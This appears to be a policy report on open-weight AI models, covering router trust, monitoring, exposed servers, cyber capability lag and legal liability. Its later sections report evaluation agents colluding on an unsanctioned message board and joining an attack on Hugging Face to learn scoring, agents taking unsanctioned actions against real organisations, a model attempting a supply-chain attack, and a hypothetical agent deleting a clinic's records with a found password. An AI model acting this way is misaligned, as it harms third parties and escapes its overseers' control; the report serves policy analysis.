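An identity test looks for output patterns typical of a particular model, and those patterns can persist after changes that ruin its answers. A reseller might reduce how much the model reasons before replying, cut off long answers, or add instructions that make it refuse more questions. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when they removed an instruction about refusing, though the trial did not isolate the instruction as the cause. Zhang and colleagues could not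 determine what went wrong with Gemini. The three resellers had almost identical scores, which might mean they shared a supplier.

A quality test can miss a substitution in the same way. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers tested the two models directly, they scored less than two points apart on graduate-level science questions, but GPT-4o-mini scored 14 percent on a mathematics contest and Qwen scored 3 percent. A customer who tested only the science questions would have seen no problem until the work became harder. Customers therefore need to test a service on their own kind of work and check which model it runs.

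### Remedies

The available remedies protect different things.

| Remedy | Hides text from the router | Prevents undetected changes to answers | Confirms the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed responses | No | Yes, in the parts the signature covers | Only on the signer's word |
| Attested router | Yes, except for sizes and timing | Yes, between the user and the host | No |
| Published host comparisons | No | No | Gives evidence for the time of the test |
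| Local inference | Yes, because there is no router | Yes | Yes, if the download is genuine |

#### Signed responses

A provider could attach a digital signature to each response, computed from its contents with a secret key. If a router then changed a command, the signature would no longer match, and the user's software could block the command. Liu and colleagues propose that the signature cover the model's name, any tool calls, and a random number chosen by the user. The random number would stop a router from reusing an old response. In April 2026 they knew of no major provider that signed tool calls in this way.

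A provider's signature on a response cannot protect passwords in the request, because the router reads them before the provider signs anything. It also doesn't prove which model produced the response. If a host of Kimi K3 signs its responses, the customer can verify that they came from the host unaltered, but must still trust the host's claim that K3 generated them. Routers that translate responses into another format would have to deliver the original as well, or the customer could not verify the signature.

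#### Attested hardware

Attestation is cryptographic evidence from hardware about which software is running on a remote machine. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues used it to build a router whose operator cannot read the traffic. The part that handles text runs in an enclave, an area of the machine that even its administrator cannot look into. The router works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code of this part. The user, or someone the user trusts, reviews it and computes a fingerprint of the finished program.
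2. When the user connects, the hardware signs a statement with the fingerprint of the program that is actually running.
3. Software on the user's machine compares the two fingerprints and sends the request only if they match.
4. The enclave forwards the request, unchanged, to a provider on a fixed list. The operator learns only what it needs for routing and billing, such as the number of tokens.

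The delay is small. The router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request, while a typical model call took about a second. An ordinary router running the same code added 3.7 milliseconds, so the protection accounted for 2.0 milliseconds. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds, and a request of 4 megabytes took an extra 183 milliseconds.

The user still has to trust several parties. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so its guarantees depend on Amazon's hardware and signing keys. A user who chose an independent router to avoid the large clouds would still be relying on one. Xie and colleagues also assume that nobody extracts data by physically tampering with the chip or observing its side effects, and that reviewers would notice malicious code. They kept the critical code to 851 lines to make review easier. In a small trial with ten planted faults, one coding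 agent found eight and another found all ten.

The operator can still see the size and timing of each piece of a response. Earlier research cited by Xie and colleagues showed that an observer can partly reconstruct a streamed answer from the lengths of its tokens. Padding the pieces to equal size would help, but the prototype doesn't do this. It also doesn't translate between formats, so an application has to use each provider's own format, which makes the router less convenient.

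An attested router cannot check what happens at the host, where the request is readable again. Some hosts of open-weight models run them on attested hardware, so customers can verify the host's software before sending anything. Customers who choose attested hosts can use only the models those hosts offer.

#### Published comparisons

Public comparisons are free for customers and can embarrass a careless host. They work best for open-weight models, because customers can quickly move to a better host of the same model. But a host could recognise the testers and give them better service than everyone else. Gao and colleagues try to prevent this by changing some of their prompts daily and testing from several regions without identifying themselves. Wu and colleagues found that the websites that rank resellers don't publish enough about their error rates to support claims about which model a service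 runs.

#### Local inference

Someone who runs a model on their own machine doesn't have to trust a router or host. They can compute a fingerprint of the downloaded weights and compare it with the developer's, which is stronger evidence that they have the right model than any test of its answers. Running locally is possible only with open-weight models that fit on the machine, and the user still has to trust the program that runs them. For example, many people install vLLM from PyPI, where the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared.

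## Monitoring and misuse when no provider is watching

A provider that hosts a model can read what its customers submit, whether that is a contract or a plan to break into a hospital's network. Running the model privately avoids this scrutiny in both cases. How much this reduces safety depends on how much misuse providers stop by monitoring, and on whether anyone else could stop it.

### What a provider can do with the traffic

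Because requests to a closed model pass through its servers, a provider can do several things about misuse:

- detect it by scanning requests and answers;
- ban the account responsible;
- patch a flaw in the safeguards for all users at once;
- withdraw the model;
- report the incident to victims, authorities and the public.

Detection starts with automated filters. Anthropic screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). But a single request often looks harmless, because an attacker can split a break-in into small tasks that a security tester might also ask for. Providers therefore look at more than one conversation. OpenAI made its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra better at connecting a user's conversations, and it refuses a broader range of hacking questions from accounts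 it considers risky.

The best-known case of misuse is a large espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Anthropic's report described about 30 targets and a small number of successful break-ins. The company banned the accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected. So monitoring ended the campaign, but only after some of the attacks had worked. Google has also disrupted a campaign that Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* describes as the first to use an AI-developed zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

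A provider can withdraw a model quickly, though not always selectively. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Nobody could withdraw Kimi K3 this way, because existing copies of its weights work without the developer.

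### What survives with hosts, routers and private machines

A third-party host of an open-weight model can also put a filter in front of the model, close customers' accounts and call the police. But a small host that competes on price has little reason to pay for a team of investigators, and some customers choose a host because it promises not to keep their requests. A customer banned by one host can also move to another.

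A router sees requests to many models, so it could notice a customer who spreads an attack over several providers, each of which sees only a harmless part. But it can also make the providers' own monitoring worse. OpenRouter normally uses shared credentials, so unless it passes on an identifier for each customer, a provider cannot tell which requests come from the same person, or ban that person without cutting off OpenRouter's other customers. OpenRouter's default fallbacks also weaken a provider's refusals, because a refused request can go to another provider. An attested router cannot monitor the text, although the provider that receives it still can.

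On a private machine, only the owner sees the requests. Developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can remove that training.

| Power | Third-party host | Router | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect abuse | Yes, among its own customers | Yes, if it can read the traffic | Nobody but the owner |
| Ban an account | Yes, but other hosts remain | Yes, but the customer can go to a host directly | There is no account |
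| Patch a flaw | Can add filters or install a newer version | Can add filters or drop a model | Only if the owner updates |
| Withdraw a model | Only from its own service | Only from its own list | Nobody but the owner |
| Report incidents | Yes, if it notices them | Yes, if it notices them | Nobody but the owner |

### Exposed servers

Some people who run models at home let strangers use them, often without meaning to. The program Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but its owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. *Silent Brothers*, a study by security researchers at SentinelLABS with the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 different exposed servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning.

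Most of the servers appeared only intermittently. The scans found 36 percent of them only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000, or 13 percent, accounted for nearly 76 percent of the 7.23 million observations. Of all the servers, 48 percent advertised tool use, meaning that the model could run code or operate other software. At least 201, or about 0.1 percent, had standard prompts that remove safety instructions. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see only the prompts that servers revealed.

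Criminals could use these servers to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. A server with tools is more dangerous, because a stranger may be able to use it to retrieve the owner's files. If the server is on a home connection, websites may also mistake an attacker's traffic for an ordinary household's.

SentinelLABS calls this pattern a "governance inversion". One company is responsible for a closed model service that millions of people use, whereas responsibility for these servers is spread over thousands of households, small offices and cloud customers, many of them hard to find. The researchers could not classify 16 to 19 percent of the servers' networks, depending on the method. Yet nearly all these owners depend on a few developers. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every measure, and 48 percent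 of the servers used the same 4-bit format, so a flaw in that format could affect almost half of them. Meta could publish a corrected Llama but could not install it on anyone's server, and nobody could order all the owners to install it.

The headline number adds up ten months of scans, so it may overstate how many servers are exposed at any one time. On a single day in September 2025, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 exposed servers. About half looked like decoys, which security companies set up to attract attackers, and removing them left 10,600. When Censys sent two simple questions, about 1,500 servers answered at least one. SentinelLABS doesn't mention removing decoys, which tend to stay online and could make up part of its persistent core. Most of the models were also small. In the Censys count, 87 percent of the running models took up 10 GB or less, compared with 1,560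 GB for Kimi K3.

Running an exposed server is also very different from using a model privately. A lawyer who runs Ollama on a laptop with its default settings doesn't appear in either count, because nobody outside the laptop can reach the model. The scans show what strangers could do with badly configured servers, but not how many people use models privately or whether those people misuse them. Owners can fix an exposed server by closing it to the internet or requiring a password, and neither step interferes with private use.

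### The case for central control

People who think that the most capable models should stay on their developers' servers can argue from three premises:

- Dangerous capabilities reach open-weight models.
- Monitoring by providers stops a meaningful share of misuse.
- Nothing else would stop it.

If all of these are true, publishing the weights of a dangerous model removes a protection that nothing can replace. Hacking is the best test case because several groups have measured hacking ability in both open and closed models.

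#### When open models would match GPT-6 Astra

Dangerous hacking skills have already reached open-weight models. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of Epoch AI's capability index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, scored 165. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

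Experiments with GLM-5.3 support this ranking. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaw behind each fix and built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

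The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found a similar lag in July. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on 70 short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

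Closed models have since moved well ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what someone with the weights could do more than what a customer could do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

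If the lag stayed the same, one could estimate when an open model would catch up:

date of match = date of the closed model + lag

GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

| Closed model | With Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months | With a lag of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | March to April 2027 | January 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | mid-May to mid-June 2027 | mid-March 2027 |

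The last column is there because Epoch AI measured the lag in October, about two months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The model came out in August, roughly four months after closed models first passed its score. If GLM-5.3 is typical, that four-month lag is a better guide to when the next match might appear.

An open model could reach Astra's score and still fail on the hard network, since AISI found that open models lag closed ones by longer on long attacks than on short tasks. Developers might also weaken or withhold their next models, as Moonshot says it did with the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even so, the recent pattern suggests that open models will have the capability by the middle of 2027.

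#### How much misuse monitoring stops

Monitoring clearly stops some attackers, but nobody knows what share, because threat reports cover only the people providers caught and there is no count of those they missed.

Tests of safeguards give a partial answer. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to talk a model into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves 8.5 percent. If attempts were independent, someone who made eight of them would have about an even chance of getting through at least once:

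1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

A model's refusals protect much less without monitoring, because people who run the model on their own machines can try to get past them as often as they like, with no provider to notice the failed attempts and close the account.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but others have found similar weaknesses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking or in biology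 that could also be used to cause harm. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed, but possibly harder to get around than those of other Chinese open models.

The remaining difficulty is that attackers can switch models as easily as anyone else. Let d be the share of misusers whom a provider detects and bans, and m the share of those who then do the same harm with another model. Monitoring prevents

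share of misuse prevented = d × (1 − m)

A provider that catches 60 percent of misusers stops 30 percent if half of those caught find a good enough substitute, and 6 percent if nine in ten do. As open models become more capable, a provider can prevent less misuse by monitoring its own customers. Monitoring is therefore most useful for skills that open models don't yet have, such as breaking into AISI's hardest network.

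Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June 2026 that it was already too late to keep offensive AI out of the wrong hands. That seems right for the abilities GLM-5.3 already has, because restricting future releases won't remove existing copies. But restricting a future release could still delay the spread of stronger abilities. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to closed models can fix their systems. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model existed.

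### Replies to the case

#### Marginal risk

Defenders of open release ask how much harm a particular model adds to what people could already do. This is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A criminal without GLM-5.3 could still use older open models and ordinary hacking tools, or hire other criminals. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, pointed out on 6 October that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

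A lack of known attacks involving GLM-5.3 weakens the case for concern only a little. A model run on an attacker's own machine leaves no record with any provider, so investigators may never learn which model helped. Criminals also need time to adopt a new tool. The Firefox experiment is better evidence of what GLM-5.3 adds, because it shows an attack that an unskilled person could now buy for about $1,000, but it doesn't show how many people would do so.

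Marginal risk also depends on the starting point. If ten releases in a row each raise expected harm by 5 percent over the one before, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small. Together, the ten releases raise expected harm by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), which a regulator who looks only at the newest model would miss.

#### Defenders need the same tools

Defenders can find flaws in their own systems using the same skills that make a model dangerous. An official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told Expert Insights that the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to uncover. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

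A provider has trouble giving these tools only to defenders, because a hospital's security tester and a thief may send identical requests. If it refuses both, the tester loses more, since the thief is more willing to break rules to find another way. If it approves selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, Apple will probably get access before the hospital does. Open models are available to the tester and the thief at the same time, and they are cheap. AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models always solved.

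Equal access doesn't guarantee that attackers and defenders benefit equally, however. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and get it to every user, while an attacker needs only one user who hasn't installed it. In the Firefox experiment, Mozilla had already found and fixed the flaws, and the published fixes helped the attacker. Giving defenders a head start with a closed model avoids part of this problem, but it lets a company decide who counts as a defender.

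#### Privacy from the provider

A provider has to scan everyone's requests to catch a few attackers. Suppose it has 10 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and its detector catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 percent of those flagged are dangerous. The people wrongly flagged will include security researchers, novelists and worried parents. If staff read the flagged conversations, thousands of innocent people lose some privacy, and if the provider automatically bans everyone flagged, they lose their accounts.

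AISI counts private hosting, which sends no data back to the developer, among the benefits of open weights. For a journalist with a confidential source, private hosting may be the only acceptable arrangement. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute said the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. If a few companies could read most of what people ask AI, they would have a great deal of power, even if they used it only against criminals.

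Advocates of monitoring can reply that automated scanning with short retention is less intrusive than this suggests. These limits help most ordinary users, but users have to trust the provider to keep to them.

#### Failures under central hosting

Keeping a model on its developer's servers doesn't prevent the developer's own mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, was not involved.

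No customer misused anything here, so banning accounts would not have helped. The agents belonged to the company that was meant to do the monitoring, and they used its computing resources. Few private owners could run 1,200 capable agents at once.

AISI had a similar failure while comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic, and some of them took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In a later post, AISI examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others install.

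These incidents undermine the idea that a model is safe because a responsible organisation runs it, but they don't show that the same models would be safer as downloads. Because OpenAI hosted the agents, METR could study their behaviour and reasoning and publish an account of what went wrong. If a private owner's agents had attacked Hugging Face, investigators might have had only the victim's records. The incidents suggest that providers need outside oversight of their own agents as well as of their customers.

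### Substitutes for a provider's monitoring

Several controls other than provider monitoring work against misuse whatever model an attacker uses. None of them can detect a plan in a private conversation and interrupt it early, but some can stop it later.

#### Testing before release

A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, and then remove some of those abilities or decide not to publish. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that the safety work achieved little.

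Tests can also underestimate a model. When researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex a larger budget for tasks it had failed, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work. A patient criminal may therefore get more out of a model than its testers did. A developer that learns this can respond if the model is closed, but not if it has published the weights.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more fundamental safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found that it was effective and selective but might not last if someone trained the model further. Developers also have to choose to filter, and British or American rules have limited influence over the Chinese developers who make most of the best open models.

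#### Customer checks by hosts and routers

The largest open models need so much hardware that few attackers can run them at home. Most would have to buy tokens or rent chips, so hosts, routers and cloud companies could verify their customers' identities and share the names of those they ban. Khawam argues that export controls can also still work after a model's release if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

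Identity checks make bans harder to evade and give investigators somewhere to start. They don't detect misuse by themselves, and a cloud company that rents out a whole server normally doesn't read the requests sent to the model on it. A chain of companies can also easily hide the real customer, as the anonymous resellers among routers show. Someone who finds an exposed server doesn't need an account, though few such servers run models large enough to be very useful.

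These checks also become less useful as models shrink. An August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match leading models within a year. If that holds for hacking, a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra could run on a home computer by about September 2027. Checks at hosts might therefore add about six months to the preparation time the lag already provides.

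#### Controls at the target

An organisation that fixes its software is safer from every attacker, including those without AI. The Firefox attack worked because Mozilla published its fixes before users received them. Shortening that gap would give attackers less time to use GLM-5.3 or any other model.

AISI's tests suggest that good security helps up to a point. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack on the weakly defended network in April, but GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into the hardened one. GLM-5.3 scores below Mythos Preview, so it would probably fail there too. GPT-6 Astra did break into the hardened network, so hardening alone may not be enough once open models reach its level. Neither network had defenders watching for intruders, who might still catch such an attack. Large banks can afford such staff, but a small clinic with old software usually cannot. Relying on the target's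 defences therefore moves much of the burden from AI companies to organisations that had no part in releasing the model.

#### Controls on dangerous materials

Someone who uses a model's advice to make a biological or chemical weapon still needs equipment and materials, some of which come from a limited number of suppliers. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, can check whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous virus and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This check works the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a closed model, a private one or a textbook. It fails if some suppliers don't screen their orders, or if the builder can make the material without them. Screening suppliers' orders also doesn't prevent cyberattacks, which require no controlled materials.

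## Who answers for harm when developer, host, router and user are different parties

After a harmful act, someone has to establish what happened and pay for the damage. A person harmed through a closed model can usually find two parties, the customer and the provider. When the customer uses an open-weight model through a router, there may be five, and each can blame the others.

### One accident, five parties

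Suppose a web-design company with six employees uses an AI agent to maintain its customers' websites. One customer is a pharmacy whose booking form sends appointments to a clinic. The form stops working, and the agent, told to fix it, finds an old administrator password in a settings file. It logs in to the clinic's server and deletes 40,000 appointments that it mistakes for test data. The clinic, which has never dealt with the company, spends $200,000 recovering them.

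The agent runs on an open-weight model about the size of Kimi K3. A hobbyist known only by a username had fine-tuned the model to refuse fewer requests and published the modified version. The company chose that version because it interrupted the agent less often, and the company's router selected the host.

| Party | What it could see | What it could change beforehand | Records it probably has |
|---|---|---|---|
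| Developer | Nothing of this request | The original model's training and licence | Tests from before the release |
| Modifier | Nothing of this request | The model's refusals | Perhaps the fine-tuning data |
| Host | The text, but perhaps not the customer's name | Its filters, and whether to offer this model | Technical logs; the text only if it retains requests |
| Router | The text and the customer's account | Its list of models and hosts | Account, time, model, host and token counts; the text only under some settings |
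| Company | Everything, including the commands that the agent ran | The agent's access, and whether a person approves deletions | The full transcript, if its software saved one |

The host and the router could both have read the deletion command in the model's reply. But they would have had only seconds to recognise it, and nothing in the command showed that the clinic hadn't agreed to the deletion. The developer of the original model knows the least about the accident.

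The clinic can start with its own access log to find the company's internet address. If the company saved no transcript, the router's records may still show which model and host answered, though not what the model wrote. If the company had run the model on its own server, it would hold the only record of the model's output and would have a motive to delete it.

### Four meanings of accountability

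Saying that a party is accountable can mean any of four things:

- Others can identify it.
- The law or a contract gives it a duty, such as testing a model or reporting accidents.
- It could have prevented the harm.
- It has to pay for the harm.

In a car accident, the driver can usually be traced by number plate, has a duty to drive carefully, controls the car and, in most countries, must be insured. In the clinic's case, these attributes are divided among different parties. The hobbyist could have left the model's refusals in place, but the clinic can't find the hobbyist. The developer is easy to find and may have the most money, but it lost control of the model when it published the weights. The company could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, but it may not have $200,000.

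Courts often tie a duty to the cost of prevention. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Suppose that approving deletions by hand costs the company $1,000 a year in staff time and prevents an accident that otherwise has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected harm is 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000, so the company should have paid for the approvals.

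The company may have had little reason to require approvals. If it owns only $50,000, it cannot lose more than that, so the accident costs it an expected $500 a year. Skipping the approvals is cheaper for the company, while the clinic bears most of the risk. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to cover the full $200,000 might insist on approvals. Making the host or developer pay would also compensate the clinic, but the company would have even less reason to be careful unless whoever paid could recover some of the cost from it.

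A court that wants to divide the bill has to estimate how much the hobbyist's change contributed. An expert could give the same task to both versions of the model in a copy of the clinic's system. If the original deletes the data in 2 of 100 runs and the modified version in 30, the change accounts for

(0.30 − 0.02) ÷ 0.30 ≈ 93 percent

of the risk. The expert would need the transcript, the modified weights and the host's settings, so a party that deletes its records can make the test impossible. Signed responses would help too.

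### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that people build from them. It calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name the model's "provider", even if other companies host it. Since August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
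- give information to companies that build the model into their products;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not these duties.

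#### The exemption for open models

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to meet the first two duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The Commission interpreted this exemption narrowly in its July 2025 guidelines. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires some users to get a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3 probably fails to qualify because hosts above the $20 million threshold need an agreement with Moonshot, and Amazon's Ergo probably fails for the same reason. A model under a plain MIT or Apache licence can qualify.

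A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption whatever its licence. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the provider can contest the presumption. A standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass the threshold if trained on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3 is probably over the threshold. If so, its provider must evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, though existing copies would remain.

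#### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a modifier normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Suppose the hobbyist fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens. By the same formula, that took

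6 × 104 billion × 100 million ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁹

calculations, about 53,000 times too few. The hobbyist therefore has none of the provider's duties, even though the change made the model more likely to delete the clinic's data. A modifier who did cross the threshold would have to document only the change, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties would apply as well.

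Compute is easy to measure, and a low threshold would impose paperwork on thousands of people who adapt models harmlessly. But compute is a poor guide to a modification's danger, since removing a model's refusals takes very little of it. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold at first.

#### Hosts, routers and users

The Act sets no duties specifically for routers. Its rules for "distributors" come closest, but they concern high-risk systems, and a router that forwards requests to a model probably doesn't distribute a system. A router that sold an assistant under its own name could become that assistant's provider. A host doesn't become a model's provider merely by running the model. The web-design company counts as the deployer of its agent and perhaps also as its provider, but it has few duties under the Act because repairing websites is not a high-risk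 use.

Other EU laws do apply to routers. A router usually handles any personal data in requests on the customer's behalf, so the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to keep the data secure and to tell the customer about a breach. These duties protect people whose data are in the requests, but they would not have helped the clinic, whose data were on its own server.

#### Compensation

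Fines for breaking the AI Act do not go to the victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as a manufacturer, regardless of how much compute the modification used. But it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the clinic could not claim. It also excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect the hobbyist.

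The Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies. For now the clinic would have to rely on national law and prove fault itself, possibly using records that only the other parties hold.

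### American law and the bills before Congress

In the United States, the clinic would probably sue for negligence under state law. The company is the obvious defendant because it gave the agent its task and access. A claim against the developer is harder because the clinic would have to show that the developer should have foreseen both the hobbyist's change and the company's carelessness. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue people who deliberately gain unauthorised access, but it rules out claims over negligently designed software. Open licences usually disclaim all liability. Those disclaimers may bind the company, but not the clinic, which never accepted the licence.

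California has its own law on advanced models, SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state implements it will matter well beyond California. The law requires transparency and incident reports, but only from developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold, so the most capable open models may fall outside the law.

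#### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
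- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published on 2 December, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

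The power to block a model matters most when the developer plans to publish its weights, because nobody can recall them once they are public. The emergency powers in the SAFE draft would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the draft this month, those measures would not begin until June 2028, about a year after open models are likely to match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking.

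The bills would also bind developers unequally. An American regulator could stop Amazon from publishing a successor to Ergo, but not Moonshot from publishing its own model in China. The government might be able to forbid American hosts to serve that model. Strict rules for domestic releases could therefore leave users of open models more dependent on Chinese developers.

The AI Kill Switch Act would be even harder to reconcile with open weights. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). If that duty extended to downloaded copies, the bill would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covered.

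The three main bills target developers, so most of their duties would not apply to a router or host that trains no models, and probably not to a hobbyist either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared an earlier draft from June with state laws. That draft required a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, but only from developers of frontier models.

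#### Who would pay

The SAFE draft's liability rule would help the clinic if the modified model still counts as the original developer's, because the clinic could then sue someone who can pay. But the developer would be liable for a change it didn't make and couldn't prevent. If the model counts as the hobbyist's, the clinic has a good claim against someone it can't find. A rule could instead hold the developer responsible only for the share of the risk that the original model already carried, which was 7 percent in the earlier test. The developer would then owe the clinic about $13,000.

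The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, drafted a much stricter model bill for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect. For five years after release, a developer that publishes weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any use of the model or by any model derived from it. All frontier developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from one of them and leave that developer to recover the others' shares. The bill would not cover the clinic's loss, which is far too small to count as catastrophic.

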